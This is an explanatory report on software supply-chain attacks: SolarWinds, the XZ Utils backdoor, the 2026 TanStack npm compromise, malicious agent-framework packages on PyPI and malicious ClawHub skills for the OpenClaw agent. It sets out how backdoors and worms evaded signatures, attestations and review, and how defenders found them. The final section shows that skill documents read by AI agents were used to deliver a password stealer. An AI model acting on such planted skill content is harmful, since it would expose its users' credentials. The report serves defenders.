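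The victims included nine federal agencies, and the main purpose was espionage, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The full campaign may have had more victims, since *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, describes the Orion updates as only one of the attackers' ways into networks.

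The event-stream attacker had to choose the target in advance, but the SolarWinds attackers could distribute the backdoor first and choose their victims afterwards. This also helped them stay hidden, since most affected customers had no intrusion to investigate.

### An alert about a second phone

FireEye, a security company, was one of the victims the attackers pursued. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told Congress how the company discovered the intrusion in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021). In late November 2020, the company's staff received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such alerts are common when popular new phones come out, and this one initially had a severity rating of zero, according to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*. The staff asked the employee anyway, and he had not registered a new phone.

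More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the investigation that followed. On 8 December the company announced that a state-sponsored attacker had broken in and accessed the tools it used to test its customers' defences, but it still did not know how the attacker had entered. After running out of almost all other leads, the investigators examined a SolarWinds server and decided to decompile the whole Orion platform, converting the compiled program back into something close to source code. They found the backdoor after going through 50,000 lines of code, one of FireEye's executives said in Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020).

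FireEye informed SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day. It then worked with Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy to trigger a shutdown feature in SUNBURST. This disabled the backdoor but did not remove the attackers from networks where they had already set up other means of access.

SolarWinds may have missed earlier chances to detect the backdoor. In January 2021 it identified two past customer support cases that it believed might be related to SUNBURST, and it was still investigating both. In the first, the company, the customer and two outside security firms had investigated suspicious activity together without finding the cause.

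The backdoor stayed in customers' copies of Orion for more than eight months after SolarWinds signed the first affected file. FireEye found it because the attackers made a visible change to an employee's account, and because its staff were willing and able to reverse-engineer a product they had good reason to trust.

### Why the usual checks passed

SUNBURST was never in Orion's repository, so neither a reviewer reading every change nor a static scanner run on the repository would have found it. Even a search of the build server would have found the original InventoryManager.cs unless someone looked during a build.

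SolarWinds signed the library after compiling it, so the signature was genuine. A checksum, a short value that changes if a file's contents do, would also have matched the download, because SolarWinds would have calculated it from the file with the backdoor. A provenance attestation might not have helped either, because the build started from the correct repository. The malicious TanStack packages of 2026 had valid attestations.

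Malware signatures did not help because SUNBURST was new. The attackers had also given its parts ordinary names that fit in with the rest of Orion. A scanner that looked for suspicious capabilities would have had trouble too, because Orion legitimately collects information about computers on a network. Dynamic analysis would have had to run for two weeks, on a machine on an organisation's network, before SUNBURST showed any malicious behaviour.

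Customers who kept their Orion servers off the internet were safe from SUNBURST even if they installed it, although this ordinary precaution did not detect the backdoor.

### Other tampered tools and updates

The 2015 XcodeGhost attack is closer to Thompson's. Attackers circulated altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, and developers who used them unknowingly built malicious code into their own iPhone apps. Unlike Thompson's compiler, the altered Xcode did not reproduce itself. In 2017, about two million people received a tampered but properly signed version of CCleaner, a computer-cleaning program. The attackers sent a second payload to only a few dozen machines at technology companies, and the SolarWinds attackers selected their targets in the same way three years later. The 2023 attack on 3CX, a maker of business phone software, resulted from another supply-chain attack. A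 3CX employee installed a tampered program from another company, and the attackers used that access to tamper with 3CX's own product.

### What a second build would have shown

SUNSPOT infected only SolarWinds' build environment, so a build made elsewhere would have differed from the one that customers received. But two builds of the same program often differ for harmless reasons. Many tools write the current date into the files they produce. Others record the name of the build folder, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. If Orion's builds varied in these ways, a mismatch between two of them would not have been a sign of an attack.

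A build process is reproducible if the same source code, tools and dependencies always produce bit-for-bit identical files. Developers achieve this by removing sources of variation, for example by fixing the recorded date and sorting lists of files before using them. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe how Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, tests for reproducibility by building each package twice in environments that differ in more than 30 ways, including a clock set 18 months ahead for the second build. By 2021, over 95% of the more than 30,000 packages in Debian's development branch passed.

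With a reproducible build, several independent parties can compile the published source and announce the resulting checksums. A user compares these with the checksum of the downloaded file and rejects the file if it doesn't match. If the builders report different checksums, Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest accepting the one that more than half of them report, so that an attacker would have to compromise about half of the builders to deceive anyone.

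A comparison like this could have exposed the October 2019 test changes to Orion months before SolarWinds shipped the backdoor. It would also have pointed FireEye's investigators to the one library that differed, whereas they had to search the entire product for malicious code. Diffoscope, a program developed by the Reproducible Builds project, unpacks two versions of a file and displays the differences in readable form.

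Only SolarWinds could have done this for Orion, because the source code is not public. The company now does something similar by building its software in three separate environments, each with different user credentials, and comparing the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three. This is a considerable improvement, but customers still have to trust SolarWinds that the builds matched.

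### Where rebuilding does not help

Independent checks are uncommon even for open-source software. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducible builds benefit users only if somebody rebuilds the software and compares the results, and package managers warn users or block the download when the results differ. It lists well-known programs that are already reproducible, such as the Chromium browser, but reports very few independent verifiers.

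Rebuilding also often fails. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026), a study of Java packages, found cases where the original developer and the rebuilder started from different versions of the source. Verifiers who see many such mismatches may treat them as routine.

Thompson's attack would defeat the comparison if all the builders used the same compromised compiler, because they would all produce the same backdoor. One remedy is to compile the compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then compile the same source again with the result. If the original compiler is clean and its builds are reproducible, the final result should be identical to it. Another remedy is a bootstrappable build, in which developers build the compiler in stages from a very small program that people can inspect. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch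 Linux* (2025) calls this a definitive protection against Thompson's attack. That seems too strong, since Thompson warned that an attacker could also hide a backdoor in hardware microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

Finally, rebuilding a program can only confirm that it matches its source. If the source or a dependency is malicious, every builder will reproduce the malicious program. The result also depends on which copy of the source a verifier uses. In the XZ Utils attack of 2024, the released source archive contained a file missing from the public repository, so rebuilding from the archive could have reproduced the backdoor exactly.

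## XZ Utils, 2024: a backdoor inserted by a trusted maintainer

In February 2024 a developer known as Jia Tan released a version of the XZ Utils compression tools with a backdoor that could give the attacker control of Linux servers. Jia Tan had done useful work on the project for more than a year before gaining publishing rights, whereas the event-stream attacker got them with one email. By 2024 Jia Tan was one of the project's two maintainers.

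The other maintainer was Lasse Collin, who began the project with a few others in 2005 and ran it as an unpaid hobby. Many basic parts of Linux depend on it. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) mentions the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and the programs that install packages.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Jia Tan's first contribution, a small file of settings for text editors, to 29 October 2021. A month later Jia Tan sent a fix for a reproducible-build problem, and other harmless patches followed. Jia Tan eventually wrote over 500 patches for several GitHub projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).

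In April 2022 someone using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin had not accepted one of Jia Tan's patches. Collin had already accepted four others. In May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow, said his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

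The messages became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy, then suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities created to push Collin into sharing control. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in data breaches. The pressure may only have hastened his decision, since Collin was already considering a bigger role for Jia Tan before the harshest messages arrived.

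Jia Tan could add changes directly to the repository by 30 December 2022 and gained the right to publish releases in 2023. Cox says Jia Tan built version 5.4.2 that March, but Collin wrote on Tukaani, the project's website, that he had made that version's release archive himself. A release archive is a downloadable file of source code from which other people build the software. Jia Tan made the archives from version 5.4.3 onwards.

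Jia Tan also gained influence over the project's testing. Google's OSS-Fuzz service feeds unusual inputs to important open-source programs to find bugs, and in March 2023 Jia Tan became its main contact for XZ Utils. In July Jia Tan asked Google to switch off one feature in these tests because it was incompatible with them. The backdoor later relied on that feature. An automated check labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a listed maintainer.

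After the attack, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's commits, the individual changes recorded in the repository. He approved most of them, often with complaints about style or small mistakes. Some were substantial improvements that he had asked for. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a study of the project's history, found malicious code in only eight commits. Judging by the others, a colleague would have had good reason to trust all of Jia Tan's commits.

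### From test files to the login service

Jia Tan published the two parts of the backdoor separately. The first was a pair of supposed test files, added to the public repository on 23 February 2024. They contained the compiled backdoor and the scripts for installing it, all compressed and scrambled.

Files like these are normal in a compression project, which needs damaged samples to check that its software handles them properly. The folder already held many, and its README, written long before Jia Tan arrived, explained that people had made many of the samples by hand and that no source existed in a more readable form. Collin points out on Tukaani that the project's test script automatically tries the files in that folder, so the new files did not look unused.

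The test files did nothing until the second part of the attack, an altered build script called build-to-host.m4, unpacked them. Jia Tan put the script in the release archive for version 5.6.0, published on 24 February, but never in the repository.

Release archives normally contain files that are missing from the source repository. Much Unix software comes with a configure script, which adapts the build to the user's machine. Developers generate this script with standard tools and usually add it and its supporting files only to the release archive, so that users don't need those tools. The genuine build-to-host.m4 is one of these supporting files, and Jia Tan altered it. *The xz attack shell script* (2024), Cox's analysis of the build stage, calls the changes fairly plausible. Jia Tan had raised the version number and updated the copyright year, so the file looked like a newer version.

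When someone built XZ Utils from the archive, the altered script extracted a second script from one of the test files. The second script checked that the build was for Linux on a common type of processor, used a particular compiler, and was producing a Debian or RPM package. If so, it extracted the compiled backdoor and added it to liblzma, the project's compression library. Otherwise it stopped, so a developer who compiled XZ Utils by hand would have got a clean library.

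The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to most Linux servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had modified it to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. The modified version loaded a library called libsystemd, which loaded liblzma. The compression code therefore ran inside the login service, with the same privileges.

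The backdoor took control through an optimisation added to XZ Utils in June 2023. A contributor called Hans Jansen had supplied the patches, and Collin had reworked them. The optimisation let the library choose, at startup, whichever version of a checksum routine ran fastest on the user's processor. The backdoor ran during this step, before the system locked the table that lists where a program's functions are, and redirected a function that OpenSSH calls when it checks a login key.

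From then on, anyone with the attacker's private key could run commands on the server with full administrative rights, without logging in. Other people's logins still worked. *XZ Utils Backdoor*, on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, notes that nobody has seen a command the attacker sent, so the attacker's plans are unknown. Lins and colleagues also knew of no evidence that anyone had used the backdoor.

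### Getting into the distributions

The attacker now needed Linux distributions to adopt the new version. Jia Tan began emailing a Fedora packager within days of the release. Jia Tan spent several weeks promoting the "great new features" in XZ Utils, according to the packager, who is quoted in a Mastodon reply to a post by AndresFreundTec.

The attacker had some reason to hurry. On 29 February a developer proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies, and the systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. According to Cox, the change would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it, although nobody involved in the change knew about the attack.

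Meanwhile, the backdoor had a bug. On 4 March, developers at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, started seeing errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks programs for memory mistakes. Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March as a distraction, then repaired the backdoor on 9 March by replacing the two test files. Jia Tan claimed that the originals had been generated from random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

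That version could also read further scripts from new test files. No such files existed yet, but the attacker could have added them later to update the attack without suspiciously changing the same files again (Solar Designer and Coldwind, 2024, *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

On 25 March Hans Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1. Other unknown accounts supported the request, and Debian made the update two days later. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

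### Half a second at login

Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, privately reported the backdoor to Debian that same day. He had been running speed tests and wanted nothing else on the machine to affect the results. In a comment under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he recalled that the login service used a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately because of wrong usernames.

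He measured where the time went and traced it to a part of liblzma that his tool could not match to a named function. He then remembered an odd Valgrind error in his automated PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier, after some package updates. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

Freund (2024) published his findings on a public security mailing list on 29 March, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. A failed login that took 0.3 seconds with the old library took 0.8 seconds with the new one. The backdoor caused the delay by searching the login service's memory for the functions it needed. Freund had first suspected that someone had compromised Debian's own package, but then found the altered build script in the XZ project's release archives.

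Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 both contained the backdoor and had reached Debian's testing and unstable branches, Fedora's development branch and the beta of Fedora 40. *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's security group, also lists openSUSE, Kali Linux, Arch Linux and the package manager Homebrew. This list overstates the danger, because some of these systems distributed an affected version but were not vulnerable to the attack. Arch, for example, does not link OpenSSH to libsystemd. Few ordinary production servers were running either version yet.

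Distributions went back to older versions within days. Package managers normally upgrade only to higher version numbers, so Debian labelled its replacement "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1". Debian also rebuilt the machines that compile its packages. Collin released clean versions on 29 May, after reviewing the project's history.

### Infected images more than a year later

In August 2025 the security company Binarly found the backdoor in 12 Debian images on Docker Hub, a public library of container images. An image is a ready-made copy of an operating system and other software, and developers often build new images on top of existing ones. Binarly searched for images built on these 12 and counted more than 35 infected images in total (*Persistent Risk*, 2025). Four of the derived images were the latest version available under their name.

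The true number may be higher. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories and no index of which images are built on which, so Binarly checked a list made by hand. It searched only for Debian images and images built directly on them.

In *Bug#1110476* (2025), Binarly asked Debian to remove ten of the images. A member of the cloud team, noah (2025), replied that the team did not maintain them and directed Binarly to the maintainers, who declined to remove them. In a reply quoted in It's FOSS's *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub*, Tianon Gravi of Debian called the possible routes of attack "wafer thin" and noted that the images were old development builds.

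Binarly partly agreed, because an attacker would need network access to a container running the SSH service, and most containers do not run it. But it objected to leaving a known backdoor where people could still download it. Some people seem to have built on these images without noticing the backdoor, judging by the images descended from them.

### Whether open source worked

Some commentators saw the discovery as a success for open source, where anyone can inspect the code, while others thought it was just luck.

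Openness helped most after Freund became suspicious. He could compare the release archive with the repository and point others to the line that differed. Another developer, Florian Weimer, extracted the compiled backdoor so that others could study it separately. By the evening of 30 March, Gynvael Coldwind's detailed explanation of the hidden scripts was on the same mailing list. SolarWinds' customers could not have examined Orion this way, and FireEye's investigators had to decompile the product to find its backdoor.

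Lins and colleagues see open source as a major strength because it allows quick analysis. But after the backdoor was disclosed, GitHub temporarily disabled the project's repository, which made its history harder for outsiders to study.

Openness did much less to start the investigation, which began when someone who happened to be measuring performance noticed a half-second delay on their machine. The test files had been public for about five weeks, but nobody found the backdoor by reading them. The activating script was also public, but only in the release archive, where few people would look.

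Readers of LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* (2024) argued about how much luck the discovery involved. One doubted that such a large increase in processor use could have gone unnoticed for long. Another replied that the slowdown might have been a bug that the attacker could have fixed. The second argument seems stronger, because Jia Tan had fixed the Valgrind problem within five days of Red Hat's first reports. If Jia Tan had also fixed the slowdown, Freund would have had little reason to examine the login service.

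Openness also let someone become a maintainer without anyone checking their identity. A company normally knows who its employees are, but the SolarWinds attackers got malicious code into a closed product without being employees. Lins and colleagues report that many experts on the XZ attack believe similar attacks are possible against proprietary software. Public review did not detect the XZ backdoor, but open source made it much easier to understand and remove once someone had noticed a symptom.

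### Comparing the archive with the repository

Comparing the release archive with the repository would have been the most useful check, as with event-stream's npm package. The activating script was in the archive but not in the repository, so a distribution that built XZ Utils directly from the repository would have received the test files without anything to unpack them. Arch Linux switched to building from the repository on 28 March.

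The release page also offered archives that GitHub creates automatically from the repository, and Freund noted that these did not contain the malicious script. But they carry no signature from the developer, so a packager who chose the signed archive because it seemed safer would have received the infected one.

Comparing a release archive with its repository is difficult because many archives differ for good reasons. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages on which popular server software depends. Only 10 used the automatically generated archive, and the researchers could not determine the exact origin of the code in 9. Most of the rest used archives that developers had uploaded separately. Reporting every extra file would therefore produce many false alarms. A better check regenerates the archive with the standard tools, or compares each supporting file with its official copy,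 and then examines only the remaining differences.

When Jia Tan prepared version 5.4.5, Collin noticed that the archive recorded the wrong file ownership and permissions. Jia Tan had probably used the wrong command but would not admit to such a simple mistake. Collin compared the archive with one he had made himself, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead, as he recounts on Tukaani. The same comparison for 5.6.0 could have exposed the altered script, unless he mistook it for a newer version.

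Lins and colleagues suggest creating release archives on an automated system instead of a developer's own computer. The system would follow instructions that anyone can read in the repository. An attacker could still change those instructions, but the change would be public.

### Checks on the build and the finished library

Limiting what each build step can read could also have stopped the attack. Compiling a library should require its source code but not its test data. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes running each step in a sandbox that enforces this separation. The activating script could still have run, but it could not have opened the test files that held the backdoor. An attacker who knew about the restriction would have had to hide the payload among the source files, where a large block of unreadable data is harder to explain.

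Lins and colleagues also recommend that projects store the commands that generate test files rather than the files themselves. Jia Tan would then have had to publish a working generator for data that was really a compiled program.

Reviewers could also compare the compiled library with its previous version. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on XZ Utils 5.6.0 and the earlier, clean 5.4.7. Language models summarised how the library's functions had changed, then judged whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 identified the backdoor from its own summaries and from those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini identified it from GPT-5's summaries, but judged the changes harmless when using its own. The models may have encountered this famous attack in training, and one retrospective test doesn't establish how many false alarms the method would raise on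 ordinary updates.

### Checks that relied on the maintainer

Several other protections depended on the person carrying out the attack. Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024) confirms that Jia Tan signed the malicious archives, so the signatures were genuine. Jia Tan also dealt with OSS-Fuzz for the project, gave the explanations for the Valgrind errors, and recommended the new version to distributions.

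Requiring a second person to approve every change would have helped somewhat. Collin would have had to approve the test files, but they would have looked like the other unreadable samples in the folder and had a plausible description. Approving changes to the repository also would not have covered the script in the archive.

Projects could instead verify who their maintainers are. New Debian package maintainers meet existing ones in person and show proof of identity before Debian accepts their cryptographic keys. Lins and colleagues consider a digital version of this check for anyone promoted to maintainer, but they acknowledge that attackers can steal identities or bribe the people who hold them. Publishing maintainers' names could also endanger those who work on privacy tools in countries that oppose such tools.

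## TanStack, 2026: malicious packages with valid proof of origin

Jia Tan spent more than two years getting a backdoor into a single project. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of npm packages within days. It spread from one victim to the next without further work from the attacker, using publishing rights that the victims already had.

### How a package worm spreads

Suppose the date library's maintainer installs an infected package. The malware searches her computer for credentials and finds the token she uses to publish to npm. It adds itself to every package she maintains and publishes the infected packages as new versions. Other developers install the infected date library, often as an automatic update, and the malware searches their computers for tokens too. TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's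 catalogue of attacks, describes this cycle.

Shai-Hulud also posted the stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories, where other criminals could find them. The repositories' names included "Shai-Hulud", after the sandworms in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. On 16 September, Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages. Several belonged to CrowdStrike, the security company that had analysed SUNSPOT. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported over 500.

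The worm can spread only from computers that hold publishing credentials. Most people who install a package don't publish any themselves, so the worm steals their passwords and keys but does not spread from their computers. Defenders have therefore focused on publishing rights. After the attack, npm tightened its rules for developers who publish from their own computers, including by requiring two-factor authentication.

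A stronger measure is to store no publishing token. Under npm's trusted publishing, a project's maintainers tell npm which repository and automated job may release its packages. When that job runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived identity token, which npm accepts as permission to publish. A worm on a maintainer's laptop then has no npm token to steal. TanStack, which makes popular open-source libraries for building websites, released its packages this way.

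### An outsider's code in the release job

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages without stealing a stored npm token or editing the release job. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the account that TanStack's creator, Tanner Linsley, wrote the same day. TanStack used GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests and releases on GitHub's machines. The attacker used a job that anyone could trigger to reach the job that publishes packages.

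Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project on GitHub, and many projects automatically test these proposals. TanStack's main tests of the attacker's proposal needed a maintainer's approval to run on GitHub, which nobody gave. But another job, which measured how a change affected the size of the finished library, started without approval and ran as part of the main repository. It had to build the proposed code to measure the size, and the build ran the attacker's program.

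The developer who wrote that job had seen some of the danger and given the job read-only permissions. Those permissions did not cover the cache, which keeps downloaded packages for later jobs to reuse. The release job used the same cache, so the attacker's program left altered files there for it to load. Two minutes after GitHub saved the altered cache, the attacker removed every change from the proposal and closed it, so a maintainer who looked later would have seen an empty proposal.

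Nearly eight hours later, maintainers accepted two unrelated fixes. Each started the release job, which loaded the altered files from the cache and ran them. The malware copied the short-lived token from the memory of the program running the job and used it to send malicious packages directly to npm. It also broke the project's tests, so the job skipped its normal publishing step. npm received the first malicious packages at about 19:20 and the last six minutes later. There were two malicious versions of each package.

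Linsley stresses that the attacker's techniques were already public. A security researcher had described the cache attack in 2024, and the attacker copied the token-stealing script from a March 2025 attack, including a comment crediting its source. As in the SolarWinds attack, malicious code entered between a clean repository and the finished product. But the SolarWinds attackers first had to break into the company's network, while the TanStack attacker needed only a GitHub account and a proposed code change.

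### What the packages did, and how TanStack responded

According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of TanStack's security advisory, each of these versions listed an extra dependency hosted on GitHub, whose install script started a 2.3-megabyte program inside the TanStack package. The program collected keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm, and sent them out through an encrypted messaging network. It then looked for other packages the victim maintained and infected them. The stricter defaults in npm version 12, released two months later, would probably have prevented the program from starting.

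The malware also altered coding agents' settings so that it would run again, as the SANDWORM_MODE malware does. According to The Hacker News, it created an access token and checked every minute whether the token still worked. If the owner revoked the token, the malware would delete the files in the owner's home folder. Victims therefore had to isolate the computer before revoking credentials, although revoking them is normally the first step after a theft.

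TanStack did not monitor its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. Someone using the name carlini posted a detailed analysis at about 19:50, less than half an hour after the last malicious release. The post-mortem credits the detection to Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity. Linsley thinks the project was lucky, because malware that didn't break the tests could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

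Removing the packages was slow because npm does not let a project withdraw a version that other packages depend on, and nearly all of the affected packages had dependents. The maintainers could only mark the versions as deprecated, which warns users, and ask npm to delete them. Linsley estimates that this left the malware available to install for hours longer.

TanStack then closed the route through which outsiders' code had reached the cache, and allowed only core maintainers to change its automated jobs. The maintainers disagreed about whether to stop accepting proposals from outsiders altogether. *After cyberattacks*, from heise online, reports that they feared discouraging newcomers, since many maintainers start by submitting a small change.

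### True attestations on malicious packages

All 84 malicious versions had valid provenance attestations. npm's *Generating provenance statements* describes how a project obtains one. The release job presents its identity token to a signing service. The service checks the token, issues a certificate containing build details, and records the certificate in a public log that makes later tampering visible.

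TanStack's attestations accurately recorded that GitHub's machines had produced the packages in the project's own release job, from the main branch of the correct repository (SLSA, 2026). The attacker did not have to forge anything, because the malware ran inside the real job and used its real identity. An attestation identifies the job that produced a package, but it does not show that the job ran only the code its developers intended.

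Attestations protect better against attackers who never get inside the release job. Later in May 2026 an attacker used compromised publishing credentials to upload three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package, directly to PyPI. StepSecurity found no matching builds in Microsoft's repository. A user who accepted only versions with an attestation from that repository would have rejected all three.

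The TanStack case reflected less badly on attestations than news reports suggested. Kurmi, for example, said that the packages had attestations at SLSA's Build Level 3, but according to SLSA, npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that no build can plant files in a cache that another build uses or access the platform's signing secrets. The TanStack attacker relied on planting such files and accessing those secrets.

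SLSA therefore argues that a platform meeting Level 3 would have blocked this attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the conclusion follows from the published requirements. However, Level 3 would not have fixed the job that ran outsiders' code without approval, and that mistake can expose other credentials. A Level 3 platform would also have built XZ Utils with Jia Tan's backdoor in it.

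Harness, a company that sells build automation software, describes a later npm worm called ChainDrop. Some of the worm's malicious packages also came out of legitimate release jobs with valid attestations.

### Checks that did not rely on the attestation

The attestations named the expected repository and release job, so checking those details would not have exposed the attack. But both release jobs had ended in failure, and a failed job should not have published anything. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have exposed the attack within minutes. Standard tools for verifying attestations do not check whether the job succeeded. The jobs failed only because the malware broke the tests, so the alert would also have depended on the attacker's mistake.

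An independent rebuild would have been more reliable, because it would not have used the poisoned cache. Comparing the published packages with the repository would also have exposed the large, unexplained file, as with event-stream.

Projects could also require a person to approve each release. Linsley points out that trusted publishing includes no such step, so once a project has set it up, any code that runs in the release job can publish. According to devtake, GitHub has outlined a scheme called staged publishing that would add a review period. An unexpected request to approve 42 packages would at least have given a maintainer reason to ask where it came from.

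### How far the campaign spread

The attack on TanStack was part of a campaign that the attackers called Mini Shai-Hulud. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket dates the campaign from 29 April 2026 and suspects a group known as TeamPCP. The campaign spread from TanStack to packages from the software company UiPath, the AI company Mistral AI and others. Mistral AI said its investigation pointed to an affected developer's device.

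Published figures for the damage count either affected packages or malicious versions, and one package can have several malicious versions. Snyk had documented at least 170 affected packages by the end of 11 May. On 12 May, NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, reported at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions, and cautioned that the totals differed between trackers and were still changing.

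The number of computers and build systems that ran the malware remains unknown. The Hacker News cites 518 million downloads, but that is the total for all the affected packages, including their harmless versions. It also reports at least 400 public repositories of stolen credentials, which are better evidence of actual thefts but still not a count of victims. The malware used the repositories only as a fallback, so many thefts would have left none behind, and one victim could account for several. When TanStack published its post-mortem, it did not know how many people had downloaded its malicious versions.

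A few victims have described what happened to them. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attackers got into the company's GitHub environment. The company found no sign that they reached customers' production systems, and it hired the security firm Mandiant for an independent audit.

The thefts led to further attacks. On 18 May someone published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code. SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors online threats, cites reports that the attackers did this with credentials stolen in the TanStack attack. GitHub and Microsoft were affected within days. By the end of that week the worm's source code was on GitHub and other people were running modified copies.

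### Microsoft's Agent Framework

On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python toolkit for building AI agents. Versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 both came from the genuine Microsoft publisher on PyPI.

The malicious versions added a file ending in .pth to the folder that holds installed packages. Python reads these files whenever it starts, mainly to learn where to find other code, but it also executes any import command they contain. The malware could therefore run without an install script or a program that imported the package. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* notes that the file in the second version was 23 bytes long, just enough to load the malware.

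Starting Python for any purpose in that environment therefore ran the malware. The package installer pip is a Python program, so even trying to uninstall agent-framework with it could have set off the malware. StepSecurity advised victims to isolate their machines before using Python or pip again, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*.

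The malware copied passwords and keys for cloud services and developer tools, and read the settings of up to 300 other running programs. It also requested new access tokens from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, although StepSecurity had no confirmation that Azure issued any. The framework kept working normally because both versions still loaded Microsoft's genuine core package.

PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, which hid the startup file better, and PyPI quarantined that version after about eight minutes, as TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports. The attacker evidently still had publishing rights, but Help Net Security found no explanation of how the attacker obtained them, so it is unclear whether an attestation check would have helped. Microsoft closed the framework's source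 repository as a precaution and at the end of November could not say when it would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

Nobody has established how many people installed the malicious versions. The package has nearly 200,000 downloads a month across all versions. TechRadar used the daily average to estimate about 150 malicious downloads. The same average gives closer to 190 for the full 39 minutes in which one malicious version or the other was available. Both numbers are guesses, and a download doesn't necessarily mean a separate victim, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

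Lock files, which record the exact versions a project uses, would probably have protected some projects, although IT-Administrator claims they would not have protected anyone. A project locked to version 1.26.0 would have stayed on it until a developer chose to update. Waiting a day before installing any new release would also have avoided both malicious versions, but it would have done little against event-stream, whose malicious version stayed available for weeks.

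This was a conventional supply-chain attack, even though the package was a toolkit for building agents. No language model had to read the malicious file or decide to do anything, and the same file would have worked just as well in a date library. Choosing agent-framework gave the attacker useful victims, because people who build agents often keep keys for cloud accounts and AI services on their computers. The malware searched for OpenAI and Hugging Face credentials as well as the usual ones. A tool that examines install scripts can examine startup files in the same way, so defenders did not need a new kind of scanner to find the malware.

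## ClawHub, 2026: malicious skills for AI agents

In late January 2026, attackers began uploading many malicious skills to ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps, and it can run commands on their computers. Most of these skills led to an ordinary password stealer, which the attackers delivered through documents that both people and agents read.

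### How ClawHub distributed skills

ClawHub worked much like npm, but its packages were mainly prose. According to the project's late-January guide, OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), a user could search for a skill in plain language and install it with one command. The command copied the skill's folder to the user's computer, and the agent loaded it at the start of its next session. A downloaded skill took precedence over the skills that came with OpenClaw.

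Publishing was just as easy. A publisher logged in and ran a command that uploaded a folder containing a SKILL.md file. Another command could upload every new or changed skill on the publisher's computer without a confirmation prompt. The guide suggests using it to back up one's own skills, but someone could also use it to publish hundreds of near-identical ones.

When Snyk (2026) scanned the registry in early February, a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least one week old. ClawHub did not review skills for security or require code signatures, and OpenClaw did not run them in a sandbox by default. The age rule may have been very new, because neither the 9 January version of OpenClaw's *ClawdHub* (2026) nor the late-January guide mentions it. A later copy of the guide on the website OpenClaw Lab describes the rule as a way to slow abuse without blocking legitimate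 contributors. A week is a short wait for an attacker, who can also prepare several accounts in advance.

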